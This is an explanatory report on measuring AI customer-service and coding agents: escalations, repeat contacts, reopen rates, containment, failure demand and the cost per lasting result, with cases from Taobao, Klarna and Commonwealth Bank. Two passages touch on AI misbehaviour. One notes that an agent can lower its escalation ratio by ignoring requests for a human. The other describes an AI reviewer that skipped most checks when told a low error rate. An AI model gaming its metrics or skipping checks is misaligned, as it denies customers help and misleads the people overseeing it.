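The most detailed evidence on what happens after an escalation comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment there in August 2024, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

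The workers were remote and earned a fee per chat, and they typically handled about three chats at once. For the first two weeks of August they answered every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them had an agent and the other 345 carried on as before. The platform labelled chats about standard issues as open to the agent. In those chats the agent identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures. A worker supervised each one and could take it over. There were three ways for a chat to reach that worker:

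- In a technical escalation, a monitoring program detected that the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could do.
- In an emotional escalation, a second program detected frustration or doubts about the service.
- In a worker-started escalation, the supervisor stepped in before either program raised an alarm.

The researchers' difference-in-differences analysis found that the duration of chats open to the agent fell by about 15.5%. They reported the fall as 16.8%, which is the coefficient on the log scale. Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, although customers rated only 17% of all chats.

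The daily analysis found no detectable change in repeat contacts, where a customer returned about the same issue within seven days. The estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +5.2. In an hourly analysis, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the agent did not materially affect whether customers' issues got resolved, but these estimates are consistent with a modest increase in repeat contacts.

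A company-wide average would have hidden the fall in ratings. Chats open to the agent made up only 5.8% of the total, and across all chats, duration fell by about 3% with no detectable change in ratings or repeat contacts. In chats reserved for people, ratings rose by 0.091 points among workers who had the agent. Those workers also switched away from such chats less often, and Wang and colleagues think the agent had freed some of the workers' attention. Pay may also have contributed, since the paper describes a quality bonus for chats reserved for people but mentions none for chats open to the agent.

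### Results for each kind of escalation

To see when human help worked, the researchers took 11,069 chats that the agent had handled and matched each one to a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish. The table shows the differences between them, with durations converted from the log scale:

| Escalation | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
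|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4, not significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Emotional | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker-started | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6, not significant | −0.86 |

The escalation ratio in this sample was 65%, which alone would make the results look much worse than they were. Most of those escalations were technical, and they ended about as well as chats that a person had handled throughout, though they took more of workers' and customers' time.

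Customers rated the unescalated chats 0.86 points lower, even though these chats took about half as long and did not lead to more repeat contacts. When each type of chat is weighted by its share of the total, the unescalated chats account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's communication style, because repeat contacts did not rise. Missed escalations are another possible cause, since customers who give up after a useless answer may leave a bad rating without coming back. The study did not estimate how many of the 3,874 unescalated chats needed a person.

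### Why late escalations are hard to repair

One example chat in the paper begins with a customer who paid 653 and got a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. After three rounds of messages, a worker took over, asked for the order number and found a service fee that the customer had not claimed back. The customer ended the chat with thanks. If the agent had repeated its answer for another four rounds, the worker would have had to deal with an angry customer as well as the missing money.

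Emotional escalations tended to happen in that later state. Technical and worker-started ones came much earlier, while customers were still fairly calm. The paper's averages imply that customers exchanged nearly seven rounds of messages with the agent before an emotional escalation, about three before a technical one and under four before a worker-started one.

Workers also did less after an emotional escalation. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model rated workers as proactive in 44% of these chats, based on the transcripts, compared with 57.5% after technical escalations. They showed about as much empathy but asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect their effort to make no difference.

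That is plausible, though an angry customer who leaves early or refuses to answer questions also gives a worker less opportunity to help. The paper also counts workers' smaller share of the whole chat as a sign of low effort, but a late handoff reduces that share regardless of effort, because the agent has already used many of the rounds.

Worker-started escalations did better than emotional ones on every measure in the table, which supports stepping in early. But supervisors chose which chats to take over, and they may have chosen those they thought they could save. A company could test timing by making the frustration alarm go off sooner in a random half of chats.

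The comparison by type is weaker evidence than the overall result. Alibaba randomly assigned the agent to workers, but the type of escalation depended on what happened during each chat. The matching used twelve characteristics, including the issue, the worker's record and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, but it could not account for what came later. In an emotional escalation, the customer by definition became frustrated, while the customer in the matched chat may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have lost patience with a person too, so the 0.93-point fall probably overstates the harm from the agent and the late handoff.

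The bias probably runs the other way for the unescalated chats. They had gone smoothly enough not to set off an alarm, which should have favoured the agent, but customers still rated them much lower.

The system is also old. Alibaba developed the agent in May 2024 and allowed it to attempt fewer than 10% of chats, so its 65% escalation ratio is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. If a newer version could resolve half of the technical cases itself, the ratio would fall to 43%, but the emotional escalations might still come just as late.

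The cause and timing of each escalation are more useful than the escalation ratio. A service team can record what triggered the handoff, how many messages the customer had sent by then, and whether the customer had already asked for a person. It can then compare repeat contacts and customer ratings between early and late handoffs for the same kind of issue.

### Requests for a manager when AI assists human staff

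A better-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that AI reduced a different kind of escalation, in which customers ask to speak to a manager. The study covered 5,172 support staff at a large American business-software company. Most of those who received an AI assistant got it in late 2020 and early 2021. Before that, customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of an employee's chats. The assistant reduced such requests by almost 25%, or about 1.5 percentage points.

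The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 model, suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only employees saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. Employees resolved 15% more issues per hour, while customer satisfaction did not change much. Requests for a manager seemed to fall most for less skilled and less experienced staff, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe those estimates as noisy.

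This result doesn't show that an autonomous agent would need fewer escalations. On Taobao, the agent spoke to the customer, and a person stepped in when it failed. At the software company, an employee ran every conversation and could discard the assistant's wrong suggestions before the customer saw them. Escalations there went from the employee to a manager.

The researchers had no data on actual escalations, so they counted requests for escalation, which they consider a better sign of customers' confidence in the employee. Counting requests is also useful for autonomous agents, because an agent can lower its escalation ratio by ignoring people who ask for a human. Those requests remain in the transcripts, so a company can count how many customers ask for a person and what share of them reach one. The count needs careful interpretation, since some customers ask for a human before the agent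 has had a chance to try.

### Estimating missed escalations

Missed escalations don't appear on any dashboard, because an agent that recognised one would have handed the conversation to a person. The most direct way to estimate how many there are is to have people read a random sample of unescalated conversations. Salesforce's team read every conversation in the first week, when there were only 126, but nobody can do that with 45,000 a week.

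Say the web shop's agent handles 5,000 conversations in a month and escalates 1,000. Two employees read a random 200 of the 4,000 unescalated ones and judge that 16 needed a person. That is 8%, or about 320 missed escalations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 200 to 500.

The employees also read a random 100 of the escalated conversations and find that 25 didn't need a person, which suggests that about 250 of the escalations were unneeded. The agent therefore handed over about 750 of the 1,070 conversations that needed a person, or 70%. Its escalation ratio of 20% is close to the 21% of conversations that needed a person, even though it made about 570 wrong decisions.

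A few precautions make the estimate more reliable:

- The readers should agree on a written definition of "needed a person" before they start, including whether a customer's preference counts.
- They should judge each conversation separately and without seeing the customer's rating or whether the customer came back, and only then discuss their disagreements.
- The sample should include conversations that timed out or that the customer abandoned.
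- Someone should check the order system as well as the transcript, because an agent can politely confirm a change of address that it never saved.

A team can find more failures per hour by reading conversations that contain swearing or repeated requests for a person. It should keep these conversations separate from the random sample, or weight them by how common they are, so that they don't inflate the estimated failure rate. Repeat contacts can also point to failures, but searching only for those misses customers who gave up.

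A language model can read far more conversations than people can, but people need to check its judgements. To test their model's ratings, Wang and colleagues had two trained assistants label random samples of 500 chats without seeing the model's answers or knowing which group each chat came from. The model agreed with the assistants at least 87% of the time on every measure.

Even that level of agreement can produce a bad count when the fault is rare. Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of the shop's unescalated conversations that needed a person and 90% of those that didn't. It would find 288 of the 320 missed escalations, but also flag 368 of the other 3,680 conversations by mistake. A manager who counted the flags would report 656 missed escalations, about twice the real number. The shop could use the flags to choose which conversations to read first, and still use the random sample to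 estimate the number of missed escalations.

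## Reopened tickets and repeat contacts

Service teams use two measures of how often customers come back after an agent has marked their problem as resolved. The reopen rate is the share of resolved tickets that later go back to open. The repeat contact rate tracks customers rather than tickets, so it can include those who return through a new ticket, a phone call or an email.

### The states of a ticket

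On Monday a customer asks the web shop to send an order to a new address. The agent replies that it has made the change and marks the ticket resolved. On a service desk set up like Zendesk's, a reply within four days reopens the ticket, and after four days the ticket closes permanently. If the customer writes on Wednesday that the order page still shows the old address, the ticket reopens and someone has to resolve it again. If the customer notices nothing until the parcel fails to arrive the following week, the complaint becomes a new ticket.

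Only the Wednesday reply raises the reopen rate:

$$\text{reopen rate} = \frac{\text{resolved tickets that later went back to open}}{\text{all tickets marked resolved}}$$

Both numbers should cover tickets resolved in the same period. Suppose the shop resolves 200 tickets in a week and 18 of them reopen, five twice. The reopen rate is 9%. A dashboard that counts reopenings instead of tickets will show 23, or 11.5%, which is closer to the amount of extra work but is no longer a share of tickets.

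The waiting period before a solved ticket closes permanently limits the reopen rate, because a permanently closed ticket can't reopen. If an administrator cuts the wait from four days to one, the rate will fall even if the agent's answers are no better. The rate can also overstate rework, because a reply that says only "thanks" reopens a ticket just as a complaint does, unless someone filters it out.

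The larger problem is the returns that never touch the old ticket. Say the agent marks 1,000 tickets resolved in a month, but 120 of those customers still have the problem they came with:

| What the 120 customers do | Number | In the reopen rate? | In the repeat contact rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply before the ticket closes | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Open a new ticket | 25 | No | Yes |
| Phone the shop | 35 | No | Only if the shop links its phone and ticket records |
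| Give up | 30 | No | No |

The reopen rate is 3%. The repeat contact rate is 9% if the shop links its records and 5.5% if it doesn't. The true failure rate is 12%, and the shop can estimate it only by checking a sample of resolved tickets, much as it would for missed escalations.

### Reopened software bugs

Software researchers were studying reopened tickets well before companies had AI agents. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) describes how a bug report usually moves from new to assigned, resolved, verified and closed, and is occasionally reopened. Customer service tickets have no "verified" state to show that a fix has passed a check. Service desks often treat four days of silence as confirmation instead, so their reopen rates aren't comparable with those from bug trackers.

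*Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) cites earlier research that found reopened bugs take longer to fix than others, especially when they are reopened several times. In the typical case the paper describes, one developer fixes the bug, then another reopens it and has to fix it again.

Bugs can be reopened for reasons other than a bad fix. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) lists poor fixes and insufficient testing among the causes, along with ambiguous descriptions and changes to what the bug report covers. *Anvaya* (2015), which analysed the event logs of an issue tracker, adds bugs wrongly labelled as duplicates and verified bugs reopened because of new information. An agent could do exactly what the report asked and still have its ticket reopened, so a team that wants to count failed fixes has to record why each ticket was reopened.

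Published reopening figures also need careful reading. *Developer Prioritization in Bug Repositories* (2017) used a set of 1,530 bugs from Eclipse, a programming tool, of which 246 (16%) had reopened. The set came from research on predicting which bugs would reopen, so its rate may not match that of the whole project. According to *Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, some projects have a "reopened" status and others don't. Without that status, a script has to look for tickets that went from resolved back to any earlier state, or it will report a reopen rate of zero.

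Faros AI's more recent comparison of teams during periods of low and high AI adoption also found a 12.6% rise in reopened tickets, though autonomous agents opened very few of the pull requests in that dataset.

### Calculating the repeat contact rate

The repeat contact rate, which some studies call the retrial rate, is

$$\text{repeat contact rate} = \frac{\text{conversations followed by a return about the same issue within } W \text{ days}}{\text{all conversations that ended at least } W \text{ days ago}}$$

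where $W$ is the length of the observation window. The calculation has three steps, and each can go wrong:

1. **Match the customer.** The company links its chat, email and phone records through an account number, an email address or a phone number. Anonymous chats are the weak point, because someone who chats without logging in and phones an hour later looks like two people. If the agent works mainly in chat and the staff mainly by phone, this gap makes the agent look better than it is.
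2. **Match the issue.** A shared order number is good evidence that two contacts concern the same problem. Reason codes are worse. Two different parcels can both come under "delivery", while a single missing refund may come under "returns" the first time and "payments" the second. Someone should read a sample of matched pairs, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did with bug fixes, and also some pairs that the rule rejected.
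3. **Set the window.** It should last long enough for the customer to find out whether the answer worked. That takes a minute for a password reset, several days for a change of address and perhaps a month for a refund to a credit card.

The company also has to decide what counts as a contact. According to Wang and colleagues, before the Taobao experiment a rule-based chatbot sorted customers' enquiries and passed on only those it had not resolved. In a service like that, the chatbot may settle a returning customer's problem without a second conversation with a worker or an agent. The rate should still include that return, because the customer had to come back.

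Reports also need a rule for customers who return more than once. Suppose a customer talks to the agent on Monday and Wednesday, talks to an employee on Friday, and returns the next week. Counting each return against the conversation just before it gives the agent two failures and the employee one. That rule is simple but unfair to the employee, who inherited a case that had already gone wrong twice. Listing first contacts separately from inherited ones would be fairer.

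Small service desks will struggle to measure modest differences. A company needs roughly 15,000 conversations for each agent to reliably tell a repeat contact rate of 10% from one of 11%. With a few hundred, it can still read the individual cases that came back and learn what went wrong.

### Two-day and seven-day windows

The length of the window can change which agent looks better. Suppose agents C and D each handle 100 address changes for similar customers:

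| | Returns in days 1–2 | Returns in days 3–7 | 2-day rate | 7-day rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 8 | 2 | 8% | 10% |
| Agent D | 4 | 11 | 4% | 15% |

Agent C writes confusing replies, so customers write back at once to ask what it meant. Agent D confirms every change clearly but sometimes fails to save it, and customers find out only when their parcel doesn't arrive. D's 2-day repeat-contact rate is half of C's, but its 7-day rate is 50% higher than C's.

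A longer window isn't always better. Within 30 days, a regular customer may well have a new delivery problem, which a loose matching rule will count as the old one. The manager also has to wait a month for the result. The web shop could use the 2-day rate as an early warning and the 7-day rate to compare its agents.

Whichever window the shop chooses, it must leave out conversations whose window hasn't passed yet, as with recently merged code. Suppose a steady 12% of customers return within seven days, spread evenly over the week. The agent handles 2,100 conversations in the first 23 days of June and, after the shop expands its role, another 2,100 in the last seven. By the evening of 30 June, the first group has had its full seven days and produced 252 returns. The second group has had three days on average and produced only about 108. Dividing all 360 returns by all 4,200 conversations gives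 a return rate of 8.6% instead of 12%.

The manager would conclude that the agent improved just as the shop gave it more work, although its performance had not changed. Leaving out the last seven days gives 252 out of 2,100, the correct 12%. The Kaplan–Meier method, used earlier for lines of code, could include the recent conversations, counting each for as long as the shop has observed it.

### Containment and lasting resolution

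Service dashboards often present conversations that never reached a person as if they were solved problems. Here is how far apart the figures can be for an agent with 1,000 conversations:

| Measure | What counts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The conversation ended without reaching a person | 800 |
| Claimed resolution | It also met the dashboard's definition of resolved, which may include silence | 700 |
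| Lasting resolution | The customer also didn't return about the same issue within the window, through any channel | 620 |

A company could report 80%, 70% or 62% for the same month. It could also divide the 620 resolutions that lasted by the 700 it claimed and report 89%. The 620 will still include some people who gave up.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), shows how hard it is to get from containment to lasting resolution. HMRC uses "digital containment" indicators to track whether people phone after using an online service. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that 97% of people who used HMRC's app in 2023, and 94% of those who used its online personal tax account, did not call any of its five main helplines in the next seven days.

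This measure is better than ordinary containment because it follows people from one channel to another. But HMRC didn't know whether people wrote a letter instead of phoning, and its systems couldn't show whether the online service had fully resolved their query. Many people also open a tax app just to look something up and would never have phoned. If only 4 in every 100 users needed help and 3 of those phoned, the app would still score 97% despite failing three-quarters of the people who needed help.

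HMRC had a weaker measure for its digital assistant, the share of users who did not ask for a person on webchat. In 2022–23, this was 66%. When the National Audit Office tested the assistant, about half of the test queries would have needed a human adviser. The two figures are a good reason to find out how many of the 66% left without an answer, but they don't show that number because the auditors chose the test queries themselves.

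By early 2024, HMRC was deflecting nearly a third of calls with a recorded message that directed people to online services. It ended some of these calls after the message, and those calls count as contained under the usual definition because they never reached a person. Only 28% of customers who heard such a message were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser. HMRC did not know how many of the deflected customers solved their problem online.

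Poor access can also keep the repeat contact rate down. HMRC advisers answered only 45% of calls in the first eleven months of 2023–24, and HMRC cut off 43,690 callers who had waited 70 minutes. People who have had that experience may not ring again, even if their tax code is still wrong.

### Failure demand

A customer's first contact can also result from a failure. If the web shop's warehouse loses a parcel and the customer calls for the first time to ask where it is, neither the reopen rate nor the repeat contact rate counts the call. The management consultant John Seddon uses the term "failure demand" for contacts that arise because an organisation left something undone for a customer or did it badly. According to the Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?*, up to 80% of calls in some call centres are from unhappy customers reporting a problem.

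The idea matters for AI agents because an agent can get credit for answering questions that should never have arisen. Suppose the shop's agent answers 5,000 customers a month who ask where their parcel is, and nearly all of them go away satisfied, so its resolution rate is excellent. If the shop then starts sending tracking emails, 4,000 of those contacts disappear. Customers are better off, but the agent has less work and a harder mix of cases, so its numbers get worse.

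An agent can also create failure demand for other teams. If it promises refunds in three days when they take ten, customers may phone the finance team on day four. A report that covers only chat will miss those calls.

HMRC estimated that failure demand caused 72% of its calls in 2023–24, up from 65% in 2018–19. The figure includes calls caused by HMRC's own errors and delays, but also calls caused by customers' mistakes and calls from people chasing progress before HMRC is late, so it does not measure HMRC's mistakes alone. At least 13% of all calls were about progress. The National Audit Office found that HMRC could not quantify the other categories or the time and money they took.

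Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025) reproduces a minister's written answer with newer figures for failure demand: 70% in 2022–23, 72% in 2023–24 and 76% in 2024–25. The minister explained that some calls count as failure demand because the customer could in theory have found the answer online. He also said that no data existed for 2021–22 or earlier, which appears to conflict with the 65% the auditors reported for 2018–19.

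The rising share doesn't necessarily mean the service got worse, because the total number of calls was falling. HMRC received 38.3 million calls in 2022–23, according to the auditors, and 33.5 million in 2024–25, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. If both counted calls in the same way, failure-demand calls fell from about 26.8 million to 25.5 million, while all other calls fell much faster, from 11.5 million to 8 million. HMRC had expected the share to rise, because as people do more simple tasks online, the remaining calls are more likely to be about something that went wrong.

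When an agent takes over a company's easy questions, the staff will see a growing share of angry, repeated and complicated contacts even if the agent does its job well. The company should therefore track the number of these contacts relative to orders or customers, as well as their share.

### Do customers return less often after talking to an AI?

Few public field experiments seem to measure repeat contacts. The Taobao experiment measured them over a seven-day window and found no clear change, though its estimates don't rule out a modest increase. Vendors publish more favourable numbers, but these don't come from randomized experiments.

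Gladly's *How do you know if your AI is actually working?* (2026) compares conversations that AI resolved with conversations that staff handled at three companies:

| Company | Reopen rate, AI | Reopen rate, staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fintech platform | 17.3% | 32.9% |
| Home décor retailer | 18.4% | 24.3% |
| Beauty retailer | 11.8% | 12.1% |

Gladly sells customer-service AI and picked these companies from among its "top performers", so the table shows results for its better customers, not typical ones. Gladly counts a reopen when a customer comes back about the same issue, so the figure is closer to a repeat contact rate. It doesn't say how soon a customer must come back to be counted, or whether the figures include returns through other channels.

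It also doesn't adjust for case mix, which could explain the whole gap at the fintech company. Suppose AI and staff are equally good: 12% of customers with easy problems come back, and 38% of those with hard ones, whoever helped them. If 80% of the AI's conversations are easy and 80% of the staff's are hard, the return rates will be

$$0.8 \times 12\% + 0.2 \times 38\% = 17.2\%$$

for the AI and

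$$0.2 \times 12\% + 0.8 \times 38\% = 32.8\%$$

for the staff. These are almost exactly the published figures. The real mix may be less lopsided, in which case the AI may deserve some of the credit, but Gladly's numbers can't show how much.

The comparison is also skewed because the AI's rate covers only the conversations it resolved, while the staff's rate covers the ones they handled. If the AI passes a difficult case to staff, that case counts only in the staff's rate.

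Gladly calls the near-tie between the AI and the staff at the beauty retailer "a strong quality signal", but it could equally be a warning. If the AI had the easier cases, it should have had clearly fewer repeat contacts than the staff, and a near-tie would suggest that it did worse on similar problems.

Gladly's main advice is that one person should be responsible for keeping the AI up to date. It describes a company that stopped updating its AI after losing the person in charge. The AI's resolution rate for conversations within its scope fell to 0.38%. The example offers little evidence about repeat contacts, but it shows that one good month isn't enough to judge an agent. An agent that gave correct answers in March can give wrong ones in June if the returns policy has changed.

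A company can make a much fairer comparison by sending a random tenth of the conversations its agent is allowed to handle straight to staff. It should count each conversation under whoever received it first, even if the agent later passes it on, and compare how often customers return within seven days through any channel. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix of cases, so the company doesn't need to sort them by difficulty.

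### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls a week

In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned job cuts based on an AI system's effect on calls, then had to back down. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bank's new voice bot found out what each caller wanted and passed the call to a suitable specialist. The union said the bot went live in June. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service roles.

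The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union complained in *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank had given no evidence for this and would not explain how it had chosen the roles. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Union members reported that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

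The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised to the 45 employees. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The statement doesn't mention the bot's effect on calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for several months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank stood by the 2,000 figure but had to concede that calls had risen.

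The bank admitted a mistake about the jobs and, according to the newspaper, a rise in calls. In these accounts, the bank does not admit that the bot failed or caused the rise. The Market Online describes the 2,000 as a reduction the bank expected, which would make it a forecast rather than a measurement.

The bank's claim and the union's can both be true. If the bot removed 2,000 calls a week and something else added 5,000, staff would have 3,000 more to answer. The bot's effect is the difference between the calls that came in and the calls that would have come in without it, which can't be worked out from the total alone. Microsoft, which supplies the bank's customer-service platform, puts the contact centre's load at 50,000 phone calls a day, so 2,000 a week is less than 1% of the total. Ordinary weekly variation could easily hide a change that small.

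Even if the call figure was right, it doesn't seem to justify 45 jobs. If those were full-time jobs of 38 hours a week, they provided 1,710 hours of work a week, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Microsoft puts the typical handling time in financial services at 6 to 8 minutes. At 8 minutes, 2,000 calls take about 267 hours, which is the work of seven people, or perhaps 14 with a generous allowance for breaks, training and time between calls. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

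The argument over total calls also left out repeat contacts. A bot that sends people to the wrong specialist, or frustrates them until they hang up, may reduce the calls that reach staff at first but increase them later. There is no evidence that this happened at the bank. To check, the bank could have sent a random share of callers straight to staff for a few weeks, then compared how often customers in each group made contact again.

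The bank has since expanded its use of AI. Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that the new platform handles more than two million conversations a month. The bank said that about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving that channel. This figure seems to measure containment. It could include customers who left the chat and phoned the next morning, since neither Tarre nor Microsoft mentions a check for later calls.

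### Klarna's repeat inquiries

In 2024 OpenAI reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries at the Swedish payments company Klarna during the first month of Klarna's AI assistant, which uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI attributed the drop to the assistant's greater accuracy. It also reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

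Klarna deserves some credit for looking at repeat inquiries, since most launch announcements report only volume and speed. But the 25% drop is relative, so it could mean a fall from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%. A month is also a short time to measure repeat contacts. With a seven-day window, only conversations from about the first three weeks would have had the full window, and with a 30-day window almost none would. The other third of the chats probably included the harder cases, so comparing the assistant with staff would have the same problem as Gladly's table.

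In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, presented this as a reversal. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski clarified his comments less than two weeks later and that Klarna kept its AI assistant. CXM (2025) reported that by November the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million.

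This story doesn't prove that the AI failed, though people often tell it that way. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is compatible with the 25% drop, because repeat contacts can fall even as more customers dislike the service. On Taobao, customers rated the chats that the agent handled alone much lower but did not return more often. The later rise from 700 to 853 doesn't confirm the drop, because it measures how much work the assistant took on, not whether its customers had to come back.

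## The cost of work that stays done

A faster agent may have a higher repeat contact rate than a slower one. To choose between them, a company can compare what it spends on each agent per result that lasts. A result lasts if nobody has to correct, repeat or undo it within the observation window.

### When the same agent tries again

Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and lasts with probability $p$, and every failure goes back to the same agent. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability $1-p$, the third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

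$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{p}$$

and the expected cost per lasting result is $c/p$.

Suppose a fast agent takes 4 minutes per attempt and 60% of its results last, while a careful agent takes 5 minutes and 90% of its results last. The fast agent needs 4/0.6 = 6.7 minutes per lasting result, and the careful agent needs 5/0.9 = 5.6 minutes. In an hour, a throughput dashboard shows 15 finished tasks for the fast agent and 12 for the careful one, but only 9 of the fast agent's results last, compared with 10.8 of the careful agent's.

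*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare language models on test questions, with the price of one attempt as the cost. Ranking models by this ratio can give a different order than ranking them by price per attempt. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tests models on a guessing game, Claude Opus 5 cost slightly less per game than Kimi K3 ($0.97 against $1.01) but nearly twice as much per win ($2.36 against $1.23).

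The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but retries usually succeed less often. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that coding agents told only that their work had failed a check repaired between a third and a half of their misses in one round. The repair round also broke more of what had worked before. If the first attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each later one with probability $s$, the expected number of attempts is $1 + (1-p)/s$. If $s$ is 0.4 for both agents, the fast agent needs 8 minutes per lasting result and the careful agent needs 6.25, so the gap between them widens.

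Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If the fast agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% on the other half, its average success rate is still 60%. But the easy tasks need an average of 1.1 attempts and the hard ones 3.3, so the overall average is 2.2 attempts, or 8.9 minutes, per task. A task that the agent can never do would be retried forever, so a company should limit the number of attempts and then give the task to a person.

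### When a person takes over the failures

If each failure goes to a person, who finishes it at cost $h$, the expected cost per task is

$$c + (1-p)h$$

Suppose the person's time costs $8 per failed task. An agent that costs $0.50 per task and succeeds 60% of the time then has a total cost of $0.50 + 0.4 × $8, or $3.70 per task. One that costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time has a total cost of $2.60, about 30% less, even though its price is twice as high. It would lose its advantage only if the person's work cost less than $2.50 per failure (the extra 50 cents divided by the 20-point difference in success). *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) reverses this calculation to find how much more reliable the more expensive option has to be. At $8 per failure, an extra 50 cents per task is worth paying if it raises the success rate by at least 6.25 percentage points.

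The $8 should be the cost of finishing a case that has already gone wrong, which may be more than the cost of handling a fresh one. For example, Taobao's emotional escalations took 50% longer than chats that a person handled throughout. At $12 per failure, the two agents would cost $5.30 and $3.40.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, adds the time an expert spends reviewing each draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works through its figures for GPT-5. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review a draft, while the model produced one in about 4.5. Comparing only the time to produce the work makes the model 90 times as fast. But experts preferred its draft to the human one only 39% of the time, and if they redo all the others from scratch, the speedup is

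$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404} \approx 1.12$$

Newer models would do better because more of their drafts would pass. But even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly could make this process only 3.7 times faster (404/109), unless the review also became faster.

Much of the cost therefore depends on how a company checks and repairs the agent's work. *READY or Not* (2026) treats cost and reliability as properties of the agent and its human oversight together, so a company can't simply copy another company's value of $p$.

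### When a faster coding agent loses its advantage

For software, the expected cost of a merged change is

$$a + v + fR$$

where $a$ is the developer's time spent instructing the agent and editing its code, $v$ is review time, $f$ is the share of merged changes that later need a repair, and $R$ is the average cost of a repair. Here are two invented agents:

| | Authoring | Review | Need a repair | Cost if a repair takes 2 hours | Cost if a repair takes 8 hours |
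|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 10 min | 20 min | 10% | 42 min | 78 min |
| Careful agent | 15 min | 30 min | 4% | 50 min | 64 min |

The fast agent saves 15 minutes per change before the merge but causes 6 more repairs per 100 changes. It loses its advantage when a repair takes more than 15/0.06, or 250 minutes. To use this figure, the team only needs to know whether a typical repair takes more or less than about four hours.

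Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and calculates it for a published experiment with consultants. The researchers had chosen the task because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per answer but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so it saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

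When failures are rare, the average repair can take many hours before it cancels the time an agent saves. The verified-fix rates that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agent and human merges differ by only 1.34 percentage points. If an agent saved a developer 30 minutes per merge, that difference would cancel the saving only if the average repair took 37 hours. Their rates are low estimates, but they suggest that for many teams, the time spent reviewing every change may matter more than the occasional fix, unless some failures are very expensive.

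Review time and the repair rate also affect each other, since a team can cut its review time by not reading the code. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When the instructions gave the drafts' error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times Lijo had assigned to checks and errors, the skipped checks saved 21 minutes per brief, but the extra errors added 135 minutes.

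### How returns crowd a queue

Work that comes back also delays everyone else's. Suppose one employee answers customers in the order they arrive. Ten new issues come in each hour and each visit takes 4 minutes on average, so she could handle 15 visits an hour. If nothing returns, a customer spends an average of 12 minutes waiting and being served. If 30% return, that becomes 84 minutes per visit:

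| Share of visits followed by a return | Visits per hour | Employee is busy | Time per visit | Time over all of a customer's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 12 min | 12 min |
| 10% | 11.1 | 74% | 15 min | 17 min |
| 20% | 12.5 | 83% | 24 min | 30 min |
| 30% | 14.3 | 95% | 84 min | 120 min |

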